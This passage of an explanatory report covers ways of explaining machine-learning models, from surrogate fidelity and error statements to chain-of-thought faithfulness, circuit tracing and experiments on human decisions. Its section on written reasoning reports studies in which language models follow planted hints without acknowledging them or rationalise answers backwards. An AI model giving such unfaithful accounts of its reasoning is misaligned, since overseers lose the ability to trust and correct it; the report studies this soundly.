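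A language model can also write the surrogate. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model and a human analyst each wrote surrogates for 32 clinical risk models. The language model could only submit queries and study the outputs, which took a median of 16 minutes per model. Its surrogate was more faithful than the analyst's for 28 of the 32. On average, its surrogates' log-odds differed from the clinical models' by 0.126, compared with 0.186 for the analyst's. For a patient whose predicted risk is 50 percent, an error of 0.126 is about three percentage points. The language model's average error was largest for neural networks, at 0.269, or nearly seven points for the same patient.

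### What a high average fidelity can hide

For a model that sorts cases into classes, such as repay or default, fidelity is the share of cases in which the surrogate and the model give the same output. For a model that outputs a number, researchers average the disagreement. The version in *ExplainReduce* (2025) is, in simplified notation,

fidelity = (1/n) Σ ℓ(g(xᵢ), f(xᵢ))

where *f* is the model, *g* is the surrogate and ℓ is a penalty for disagreeing, such as the squared difference. Confusingly, a lower value is then better.

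Fidelity is an average over cases. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 applicants and gets 200 wrong, and a surrogate matches the model on 900 of them. The surrogate's fidelity is 90 percent regardless of how many of the 100 mismatches are among the model's 200 errors.

| Where the 100 mismatches fall | Fidelity over all 1,000 cases | Fidelity on the 800 the model gets right | Fidelity on the 200 it gets wrong |
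|---|---|---|---|
| All among the model's errors | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| Spread evenly | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| All among its correct predictions | 90% | 87.5% | 100% |

In the top row, the surrogate misdescribes the model in half of the cases where the officer most needs to understand it. It also makes the model look better than it is. With only two classes, a surrogate that differs from a wrong prediction must be right, so this surrogate is right about 900 applicants, while the model is right about 800. An officer who checked the surrogate's rules against experience would find them sensible and would have no warning of 100 of the model's mistakes.

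This could easily happen if the errors come from a pattern in the model too intricate for a short tree to copy. The remedy is to measure fidelity separately on the model's errors, which requires past cases with known outcomes.

A high average fidelity can also be uninformative. If a model approves 90 percent of applicants, a surrogate with the single rule "approve everyone" has a fidelity of 90 percent. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) proposes scoring surrogates by how much they improve on a simple reference predictor like this one. The paper applies the score to local surrogates, such as those LIME fits. In one experiment, the surrogate scored markedly worse close to the case it was meant to explain than over the whole neighbourhood. Most of the sampled points lay farther away, where the surrogate fit better, and this raised the average. The paper recommends keeping the average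 but also checking the regions that matter for the explanation's purpose. *Context-Adaptive Inference* similarly advises developers to flag regions where a global surrogate is unreliable.

A surrogate that closely matches a model may still predict real outcomes poorly. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers. Some had high fidelity but lost the network's accuracy advantage over a simpler model. In several cases the surrogate predicted the real outcomes less well than a linear model trained directly on the data. A bank that wants simple rules about borrowers should therefore fit them to borrower data rather than to a model's predictions.

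### Global importance and partial dependence

Developers can also summarise how a model's output responds to each feature, instead of imitating the model. The simplest summary ranks features by global importance, usually in a bar chart. A common measure is *permutation importance*, which developers compute by shuffling one feature's values among all the applicants, running the model again and measuring how much worse its predictions become. Another is the average size of each feature's Shapley values over all cases.

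In the one-feature loan model, shuffling the record of missed payments changes the value for half of the applicants. Their predicted risks move by 20 points, so the average change across all applicants is 10 points. Shuffling high debt does not change the predictions. The resulting ranking is correct for this model, but it does not show whether a missed payment raises or lowers the risk. Shuffling also creates unrealistic applicants, as filling in unknown features independently does.

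*Partial dependence* adds the direction. The software sets one feature to the same value for every applicant, leaves everything else alone and averages the predictions, then repeats this for other values:

PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, the other features of applicant i)

The person receiving the explanation sees a curve of the model's average output against the feature. For the loan model, the curve has two points, 10 percent with no missed payment and 30 percent with one. *Context-Adaptive Inference* suggests showing such curves as a readable aid alongside a surrogate model that has become too complex.

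An average curve can hide opposite effects. If a longer loan term raised the predicted risk by ten points for tenants and lowered it by ten points for homeowners, and half of the applicants were tenants, the curve would be flat and an officer would conclude that the loan term makes no difference. Drawing a separate line for each group would reveal the opposite effects, but somebody has to think of the right groups. Partial dependence also runs the model on unrealistic applicants, for the same reason that shuffling does. Neither method uses the true outcomes of individual cases to show the explainee where the model fails.

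### Stating how often and where the model errs

A bank can tell its officers how often a model is right without explaining how the model calculates its answers. Ma counts performance figures as global explanations because they help people understand the model. In the experiments Ma surveyed, researchers mostly presented a single accuracy figure and occasionally a more specific one, such as the false alarm rate.

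To produce the statement, developers need cases that were not used to train the model and whose outcomes are known. They compare the predictions with the outcomes, first for all the cases and then for groups of them. Suppose the model with 200 errors in 1,000 cases made 80 of those errors among 200 self-employed applicants. It is then right for 60 percent of the self-employed and 85 percent of everyone else. The officer can read "Right 80 percent of the time, but only 60 percent for the self-employed" in a few seconds and gets the information that was missing from the surrogate with 90 percent fidelity.

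The kind of error also matters. If one borrower in ten defaults, a model that never predicts default is right 90 percent of the time but misses every defaulter. A useful statement of accuracy therefore gives separately how many defaulters the model misses and how many good borrowers it flags.

The reliability of an error statement depends on the test cases. Ma notes that accuracy on new cases can differ from the estimate. Estimates for small groups are also less precise. With 20 self-employed applicants in the test set instead of 200, the 60 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 21 points either way. The statement also covers only the groups that somebody chose to examine, and it doesn't explain the errors, so the officer can't tell which self-employed applicants the model has misjudged.

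### The reasoning a language model writes out

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, calculates its output from billions of weights. Its input is text, with no fixed list of features to rank or plot. It can, however, write out steps of reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. This text is itself an output of the model and may not match the calculation that produced the answer, even though it reads like the plain-language account an explainee wants. Researchers call the degree to which the text matches the calculation *faithfulness*.

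Researchers can test a model's stated reasoning by planting a cause for its answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions that cause. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly downloadable models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor. Another told the model that it had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young had another AI model judge whether the reasoning acknowledged depending on the hint.

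Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of the 10,276 answers they switched. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent and had little to do with their size. It also depended heavily on the kind of hint, at 35.5 percent for the supposed earlier answer and 79.4 percent for a stolen answer key.

The rates depend on how the cases are scored. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 percent. The wording of the hints may also matter. Young found a rate of 74.8 percent for the model DeepSeek-R1, while Yanda Chen and colleagues found 39 percent in 2025 with less explicit hints. Comparisons within a single study are more informative. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention such hints significantly more often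 than other models.

A user who reads only the final answer learns much less. In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the answers that followed. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

Because planted hints are artificial, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used ordinary questions in reversed pairs in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned from the hemispheres and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually answered no again, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Across 15 models tested on 4,834 pairs, the share with such systematic contradictions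 ranged from 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49 percent for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers acknowledge that the reversed wording might sometimes have led a model to recall different facts. A model could also answer both questions consistently and still give a false account of its reasoning.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked instead whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. This is a simulation test with other AI models as the observers. Eighteen models judged cases such as whether a patient has heart disease or a person earns more than $50,000, and explained their answers. Five observer models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case that differed in at most two features, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that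 the explanation achieved:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them, they have gained 9 of a possible 30 points, for a score of 30 percent. Scores across the 18 models ranged from 11 to 36.5 percent. But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every observer who read them predicted wrongly. For example, GPT-5.2 declined to swerve a car away from four men and into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it did swerve when the researchers swapped the genders.

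Part of the improvement may come from reading any sensible explanation. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, scores fell by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which is small next to total scores of 30 percent or more for the models in that comparison. The drop was consistent, though, so a model's own explanation does seem to contain information about that model that an outsider cannot supply.

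Even when the reasoning affects the answer, a reader may not be able to tell which steps affected it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cut off mathematical reasoning after each step and had the model finish it 50 times, to see how the step changed the chance of reaching the original answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. One remark changed nothing, while the other raised the chance from about 52 to 94 percent. Only about 2 percent of the steps written by a small model made a clear difference. AI judges that read the text were poor at finding these steps, and even judges trained for the job found only a fraction of the important steps in correct solutions.

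Developers have not settled on a standard test of faithfulness. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both report some measurements of it but use different methods, and no leading developer reports a comprehensive set.

### Internal features and circuits

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to find the calculation that happens inside the network. They use "feature" to mean a pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, rather than an input such as income. This report calls these patterns *internal features*. A *circuit* is a chain of internal features that influence one another and lead to an output.

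In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the network with a more readable version, which has 30 million internal features and was trained to reproduce the activity of the original parts. For each prompt, they recorded which of these internal features were active, calculated how strongly each affected the others, and removed the minor ones. The person receiving the explanation sees a diagram of labelled concepts joined by arrows. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, an arrow runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", and arrows from "Texas" and "capital" both lead to "Austin".

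The diagram describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it by intervening in the original model. When they replaced its internal features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

A medical example shows what a circuit can add to a list of feature contributions. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. A list of contributions could show that the pregnancy and blood pressure mattered. The circuit also contained an intermediate step in which features inside the model represented preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about appetite, which fits an alternative diagnosis.

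These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then only into a small part of the mechanism. Each diagram also covers a single prompt, so it is a local explanation of how the model computes. Such a diagram can still expose false reasoning. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites cases from the same study in which the model worked backwards from a given answer to a plausible derivation, which was visible in the circuit but not in the text.

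Researchers built replacements because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Several groups questioned that premise in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be about as compact as circuits made of learned features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron, for example, promotes the name "John" for both a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel, so its effect is the same even though the subjects are unrelated. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that short descriptions can capture what neurons do. Studying neurons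 directly would remove the mismatch between the replacement and the original, but a reader would still have a very large number of neurons to understand.

Another approach translates the activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an internal state in words and a second to reconstruct the state from the description. The second model can reconstruct the state well only if the description carries information about it, but the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true.

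In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools help predict a model's behaviour. In one of their cases, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made this error once in 30. An AI predictor had to judge whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. Three tools for reading internal activity, including the one that produces sentences, gave the predictor no advantage over reading the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other.

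Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from a full account of how networks work to nearer-term safety problems. One reason was that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so findings about the faithfulness of older models' written reasoning may not carry over.

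### How the forms compare

The entries for reading effort below are estimates from the length and difficulty of each form, not measurements.

| Form | Fidelity | Reading effort | Does it reveal where the model errs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short formula, tree or additive model | Exact | Low at first, rising with each feature or rule | Only if the reader recognises a bad rule |
| Surrogate tree or rules | Varies, and can be much lower on the model's errors | Low | Unreliably, and it can make the model look better than it is |
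| Global importance and partial dependence | Correct as averages, but can hide opposite effects | Low | No, though a suspicious feature may prompt a check |
| Accuracy and typical errors | Does not describe the calculation | Very low | Yes, for the groups that developers tested |
| Written reasoning | Partial: in Young's test, 39.7 to 89.9 percent of hint-driven answers came with an acknowledgement | Moderate to high | Sometimes, if the reader spots a faulty step |
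| Internal features and circuits | Partial, and hard to verify | Very high, usually for specialists | Sometimes, for single prompts |

A bank could combine two of these by giving its officers a short decision tree and the tree's error rates for different groups of applicants. The officers could then see exactly how the tree reaches its results and how often it is wrong for each group. This would work only if a tree short enough to read were accurate enough to use.

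## How an explanation could change a decision

Loan officers could read a surrogate tree, a list of feature contributions or a statement of error rates, and still decide about applicants exactly as before. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), works out what has to be true for an explanation to improve their decisions. It starts from three things that a person might understand:

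- the true mapping from cases to answers, *f*, such as which applicants will repay
- the model's mapping from cases to predictions, *g*
- the model's errors, meaning the cases where *f*(x) ≠ *g*(x).

The applicants can be plotted as points on a chart of income against debt. One line separates those who will repay from those who will default, and another separates those the model predicts will repay from those it predicts will default. The model is wrong about the applicants between the two lines.

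Chen, Feng and colleagues collected 32 papers that tested explanations on people, and matched every quantitative measure of understanding to one of three things a person could know: the model's mapping from inputs to outputs, the truth, or the model's errors. Simulation measures how well people know the mapping. Decision accuracy measures how well they know the truth, which is what a loan officer needs to know. When there are only two possible answers, knowing the model's errors would be just as useful.

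### What people can learn from a model's explanation

Suppose an officer has the application and the model's prediction. Chen, Feng and colleagues prove that an explanation derived only from the model cannot then improve the officer's understanding of the correct answer or of the model's errors, unless the officer already knows something about the task. The same explanation can improve the officer's understanding of how the model turns applications into predictions, which would help the officer guess a prediction if the software hid it.

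The proof relies on the fact that the calculation, as with feature contributions, uses no information about whether the applicant will repay. Two people with identical applications therefore get identical explanations, even if one later repays and the other defaults. The proof also assumes that the prediction is the best answer the model can give, so an explanation can't reveal a better one.

The paper illustrates this with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. The model predicts "sports" and highlights the word "basketball". The alien learns that the model connects this string of characters with sports, and can use this to guess the model's later predictions. But it cannot tell whether the connection is correct, while a human reader can see immediately that it is.

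Knowledge of *relevance* (whether a feature should count at all) and *mechanism* (how it should count) helps a reader catch errors. For example, someone who believes that education makes reoffending less likely has reason to doubt a prediction of reoffending based on a defendant's many years of schooling.

Such beliefs can also mislead. A model for detecting fake reviews of Chicago hotels treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. People who invent a stay are less likely to mention details more specific than the city, such as a street or neighbourhood. A reader who dismissed the word as an obvious mistake would have rejected useful evidence. The explanation could prompt readers to work out the reason and learn something about fake reviews, but it didn't state the reason itself.

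Chen, Feng and colleagues suggest adding information about the truth to the explanation. For example, it could show that the model is right 90 percent of the time when "Chicago" is an important feature.

### Removing and contradicting people's knowledge

The researchers also ran an experiment in which 242 people judged whether eight individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. Each individual was either in their twenties with a master's degree or in their late forties with only a middle-school education. The researchers made up the predictions, along with explanations that highlighted either age or education, to control whether each agreed with people's beliefs.

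Of the participants, 106 saw the labels "feature A" and "feature B" instead of "education" and "age". This group agreed with 70.64 percent of the predictions, compared with 54.32 percent for participants who saw the real labels. That would mean people follow a model more when they have no knowledge to judge it by. However, the first group's agreement rates for each type of case, listed in an appendix, average only about 45 percent. Both figures can't be right, and if the lower one is, people followed the model less when they didn't know what the features were.

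The test of contradicted knowledge used the 70 participants who saw the real labels and believed that income rises with education and age, and that education matters more. They agreed with a prediction that matched these beliefs 90.71 percent of the time when the explanation highlighted education, and 83.57 percent of the time when the explanation for the same prediction highlighted age. The prediction itself mattered far more, as they agreed in only 22 to 25 percent of cases when it contradicted their beliefs.

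These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. Participants' own knowledge affected how they used an explanation, but the experiment does not show that this improved their answers. The researchers say the experiment does not directly validate their theorems.

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) looked at how explanations affect decisions. Twenty-six people, most of them experienced with machine learning, thought aloud while judging incomes or guessing professions from biographies. Some overrode the AI because they already had a strong view of the answer. One participant ignored a prediction about a truck driver because they knew some haulage work pays well. Others disagreed with the weight the AI gave a feature, or drew on general beliefs about AI, such as that it does badly on rare cases.

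People often gave up a correct answer after seeing a wrong prediction explained with feature contributions. Participants who had first answered correctly alone kept their answer 13 of the 31 times this happened. When the explanation instead showed two similar past cases with their true outcomes, they kept it 24 of 38 times. The numbers are small, and no group saw predictions alone, so the predictions themselves may have caused many of the changed answers. But the difference fits the theory, because past outcomes contain information about the truth that contributions lack.

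### What an explanation adds for an ideal decision-maker

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) approach the problem through decision theory in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They imagine an ideal agent who knows how often every combination of features, prediction and outcome occurs, and who always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. With information V, the agent can expect

R(V) = E_V [ max over *a* of E( u(a, s) | V ) ]

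Here *s* is the truth (such as whether the applicant will repay), *a* is the action and *u* is the payoff. If a correct decision scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0, R(V) is the agent's decision accuracy.

Let X be the features, Ŷ the prediction and Z an explanation computed from them. Proposition 1 of the paper is that

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The explanation does not change this agent's expected payoff. The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce one piece of information from another without knowing the truth, the result cannot be worth more than the original. An agent who has the features and the prediction can compute the explanation from them, so adding it cannot raise the expected payoff. It cannot lower the payoff either, because the agent can ignore it.

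In the one-feature loan model, an agent who knows the applicant has missed a payment can work out the 10-point contribution without software. If the agent also sees every input the model uses, even the prediction is redundant, so R(X, Ŷ) = R(X).

Real people are clearly different. In the experiment with plates of food, the AI's predictions helped people even though they could see each plate. People also leave much of a prediction's value unused. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 5,524 people's judgements of whether videos were fake. The AI's predictions captured about 65 percent of the value of all the available information, but the decisions people made with those predictions captured only about 30 percent.

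An explanation could help people who read the features imperfectly. For example, a list of each feature's contribution can draw attention to a missed payment that someone overlooked in a long file. An explanation may also help people who understand the case but choose badly under time pressure, by making it easier to judge whether the prediction is right. Guo, Ustun and Hullman add that neither would help a person who has no idea how features or predictions relate to outcomes. That person would need an explanation that directly contains information about the truth, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

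### Three values of an explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman use the ideal agent to define three quantities that researchers can measure.

| Value | Definition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | R(X) − R(no information about the case) | The most that anyone could gain by using the features perfectly |
| Human-complementary | R(X) − R(people's decisions without the explanation) | How much of the useful information is missing from people's decisions |
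| Behavioural | Average payoff with the explanation − average payoff without it | What people actually gain |

Suppose an ideal agent could judge 90 percent of loan applicants correctly from their features, while treating all applicants the same would be right for 70 percent. The theoretical value is the difference, 20 percentage points. It is the same for every explanation because it measures how much room the task leaves for improvement.

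Now suppose an agent who saw only the decisions officers made without the explanation could reach 80 percent accuracy. The human-complementary value is then 10 points. The officers' own accuracy may be lower than 80 percent, since the agent would correct for any consistent mistakes. If the officers score 78 percent without the explanation and 81 percent with it, the behavioural value is three points.

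Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied these measures to earlier experiments and to a simulated audit of language models. In one experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. The explanations contained little information that people's decisions didn't already reflect, and their effect on accuracy ranged from a two-point drop to a one-point gain. In another, people looked for fake hotel reviews, a task they were bad at. Highlighting the words the model weighted most heavily raised their accuracy by ten points, but highlighting random words raised it by seven. A positive behavioural value therefore does not prove that the content of the explanation caused the improvement.

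Guo, Wu and colleagues tried to design explanations around the information people lack. They had 421 people estimate the prices of 12 houses and then revise the estimates after seeing an AI's predictions. The researchers showed participants six features but disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One of the AI models used all six.

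People's average error fell by 5.96 percentage points when they saw this model's predictions, and by 5.88 points when they also saw ordinary SHAP contributions. It fell by 6.94 points when the explanation also highlighted features that gave the model useful information missing from earlier participants' estimates. With another model that did not use the disguised features, the same kind of explanation reduced the error by only 5.31 points.

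The gain of about one point came from a task the researchers designed so that people would lack information. The highlights also depended on actual sale prices and people's earlier estimates, so they contained information from outside the model, as Chen, Feng and colleagues recommend.

### When the explanation is the same for every case

Neither theory has yet been tested directly with model-level explanations, but both imply that these can help only by changing how the officer interprets information that varies between applicants, such as the application, the prediction and anything else the officer knows. A formula, a surrogate tree or a table of error rates is the same for every applicant, so it cannot by itself show which ones will default. In the notation above, R(Z) equals the payoff with no information about the case.

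An explanation could reveal what the model leaves out. The formula of the one-feature loan model shows that the prediction ignores debt and a job the applicant lost last week. An officer who knows about the lost job can then adjust the prediction without counting the same fact twice. How much to adjust depends on how job loss affects repayment, which the officer cannot learn from the formula.

It could also help the officer recognise the kinds of cases where the model fails. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can go wrong in snowy landscapes. Experienced photographers often override it there, without needing an explanation of each shot.

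A numerical example shows how much this could improve decisions. Suppose 80 percent of cases are ordinary and 20 percent are unusual. The model is right in 90 percent of ordinary cases and 50 percent of unusual ones, while the person alone is right in 70 percent of each kind.

| Policy | Ordinary cases | Unusual cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide alone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Always follow the model | 90% | 50% | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82% |
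| Override the model in unusual cases | 90% | 70% | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86% |

Knowing the model's weights provides the extra four points only if the person can infer from them where the model fails. Suppose the unusual cases are self-employed applicants, and the model puts a heavy weight on last year's income. An officer who knows that self-employed people's incomes swing from year to year might work out that the model is unreliable for them, but an officer who doesn't know this would see only a large weight. Telling officers that the model is "right for only 50 percent of the self-employed" removes the need for this inference, although they still have to know that their own judgement is better than that.

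The officer also has to override the right cases. If *h* is the share of unusual cases they override and *q* the share of ordinary ones, then

accuracy = 0.82 + 0.04*h* − 0.16*q*

An officer who overrides every unusual case and a quarter of the ordinary ones is back at 82 percent. An explanation that makes people more suspicious of the model in general could therefore leave them worse off than following it would.

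Even under the best policy in the table, people follow wrong advice in 8 percent of all cases, because the model gets a tenth of the ordinary cases wrong. The usual definition counts these as overreliance. Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by its outcome. If two identical loan applications receive the same prediction and only one borrower repays, then under this definition the officer should have followed the model once and rejected it once. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the officer followed the model or the human, whichever was more likely to be right.

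### Explanations that let people check the answer

To do better than 86 percent, the person would have to recognise individual mistakes. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help with single decisions to the extent that they let people verify the answer. In their main example, an AI reports that a maze has a path to the exit and draws it, so a person can follow the line in seconds instead of searching the whole maze. The check can only confirm the AI's answer, because a drawn path that runs through a wall does not prove that there is no other way out.

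An explanation can make even a poor model useful if it lets people check the model's answers. Suppose a person choosing among 1,000 possible labels for each image is right half the time, and a model is right only 10 percent of the time. If the explanations always let the person tell whether the model is right, the person can accept its correct answers and label the remaining images alone, which raises the person's accuracy from 50 percent to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55 percent.

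Whether an explanation lets people check a model's answer depends on the task as well as the format. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm where Einstein was born. Highlighted praise from the opening lines of a film review doesn't confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Feature contributions have the same weakness. A model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer, so that nothing looks wrong, and a careful reader may reject a right answer because the model's reasons for it are bad.

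An explanation may describe a model accurately without helping people verify its answer. Fok and Weld point out that the weights of a large linear model describe its calculation exactly, but nobody could feasibly use them to check an answer. An explanation that misdescribes how the model found its answer could still help with a single decision if it contained a proof that the answer was correct.

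Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments to support their argument. In the five where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, people with AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Only three of the other 24 showed this improvement, and in those three, giving people predictions with confidence scores but no explanations also produced it. The difference is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, in a paper meant to account for the results. The five successes also came from mazes and question answering, where answers are easier to check than forecasts about people.

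A more recent experiment shows that people will check evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Participants could accept each verdict or call for more research, and all could click to open the two documents behind it. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Participants accepted 73 percent of correct verdicts and 36 percent of incorrect ones, with no significant difference between the types of explanation.

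Participants reported using the documents in 67.8 percent of their decisions, more often than any other source. But written explanations seem to have replaced some of the checking. Of the people without an explanation, 83 percent opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those with one. Because everyone had access to the documents, the experiment cannot show how much the documents improved decisions.

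Guo, Ustun and Hullman dispute that verification is essential. Telling people the model's error rates doesn't verify any individual answer, but it can show them when to rely on their own knowledge. The four points gained in the example above would come from this kind of information.

No explanation can prove today that someone will repay a loan next year, so loan officers may have to depend on checking some of the information that went into a prediction. If the feature contributions show that a missed payment raised an applicant's predicted risk, an officer can ask whether the applicant really missed it or the bank recorded it by mistake.

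## Experiments that show people how the model works

A model-level explanation can improve decisions only if it helps people see when to depart from a prediction. To test this, researchers can show everyone the same predictions, show only some of them how the model works, and compare the two groups' decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four such experiments with 3,800 people.

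### Apartment prices with visible and hidden weights

American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. They saw eight features of each apartment and a price predicted by a linear regression. The model used all eight features for some participants and only the number of bathrooms and the floor area for others. Some participants also saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom.

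The researchers built the two models to give the same predictions for these apartments, rounded to the nearest $100,000, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the models were presented. People who could not see the weights had AI-only support, so they serve as the baseline.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After ten practice apartments with their true prices, participants saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The table shows the average results for the first ten new apartments, which had ordinary layouts.

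| Group | Error in guessing the prediction | Gap between own estimate and prediction | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible weights | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Two features, hidden weights | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, visible weights | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight features, hidden weights | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

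Seeing two weights cut people's error in simulating the model by more than a third, but the group that saw eight weights simulated it worst of all.

People who could simulate the model better did not follow it more closely. The researchers had expected people with two visible weights to stay nearer to its predictions than people with eight features and hidden weights, but found no significant difference. People with two visible weights did report slightly more confidence in the predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the people using it, so they would have done better to copy its predictions.

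The last column separates the effect of having the model's prediction from the effect of seeing its weights. Having a model reduced people's error by nearly $100,000. Seeing the weights made almost no difference when the model used two features, and increased the error by $14,000, about 1 percent of the average price, when it used eight.

### Apartments that the model overpriced

The researchers used the last two apartments, both one-bedrooms, to test whether people could correct a large mistake by the model. One was a real apartment with two bathrooms, and the other was an invented one with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so the three bathrooms alone added $1.05 million to the invented apartment's predicted price. The researchers had expected that seeing the model's weights would help people notice the problem.

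The opposite happened. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who could not. For the two-bathroom apartment, the two groups' estimates differed from the prediction by similar amounts, but the estimates of those who could see the weights were further from the actual selling price. People with no model were more accurate on this apartment than people with one.

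New York prices are unusually high, so participants may have had little sense of what was reasonable. In the second experiment, the researchers divided the prices by ten to match typical American ones and recruited 750 new people. The results were much the same. Seeing the weights of a two-feature model helped people predict its prices but did not make them follow it more, and people who saw a model's weights corrected its price for the three-bathroom apartment less.

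The third experiment, with 1,000 people, changed the order of events. Participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they saw any model, and then revised their estimates with its help. This allowed the researchers to calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |prediction − first estimate|

A value of 1 means the person adopted the prediction, and 0.5 means they moved halfway towards it. This measure also did not differ significantly between people who saw two features with visible weights and people who saw eight features with hidden weights. But this time, visible weights did not make people worse at correcting the predictions for the unusual apartments.

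In a pilot study, people saw the model after each first estimate, and those who could see its two weights began to make first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen. The researchers therefore collected all the first estimates before showing people the model. The 2018 version of the paper suggests that people in the pilot were using the model's figures of $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to price the next apartment. They had thus learned a way of valuing apartments from the weights, including the model's exaggerated value for extra bathrooms.

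In the fourth experiment, 800 people used the two-feature model without first guessing its predictions. Some saw a warning to take into account an apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers tested the three-bathroom apartment again, along with a version of only 350 square feet. The model overpriced both, so a lower estimate from a participant suggests a better correction, although invented apartments have no true price to check against.

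| Average estimate | Visible weights | Hidden weights | Visible weights and warning | Hidden weights and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who could see the model's weights again gave estimates about $110,000 closer to the model's mistaken estimate than people who couldn't. With the warning, the difference disappeared for the larger apartment and shrank to $50,000 for the smaller one, which could be due to chance.

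### Did the weights overload people?

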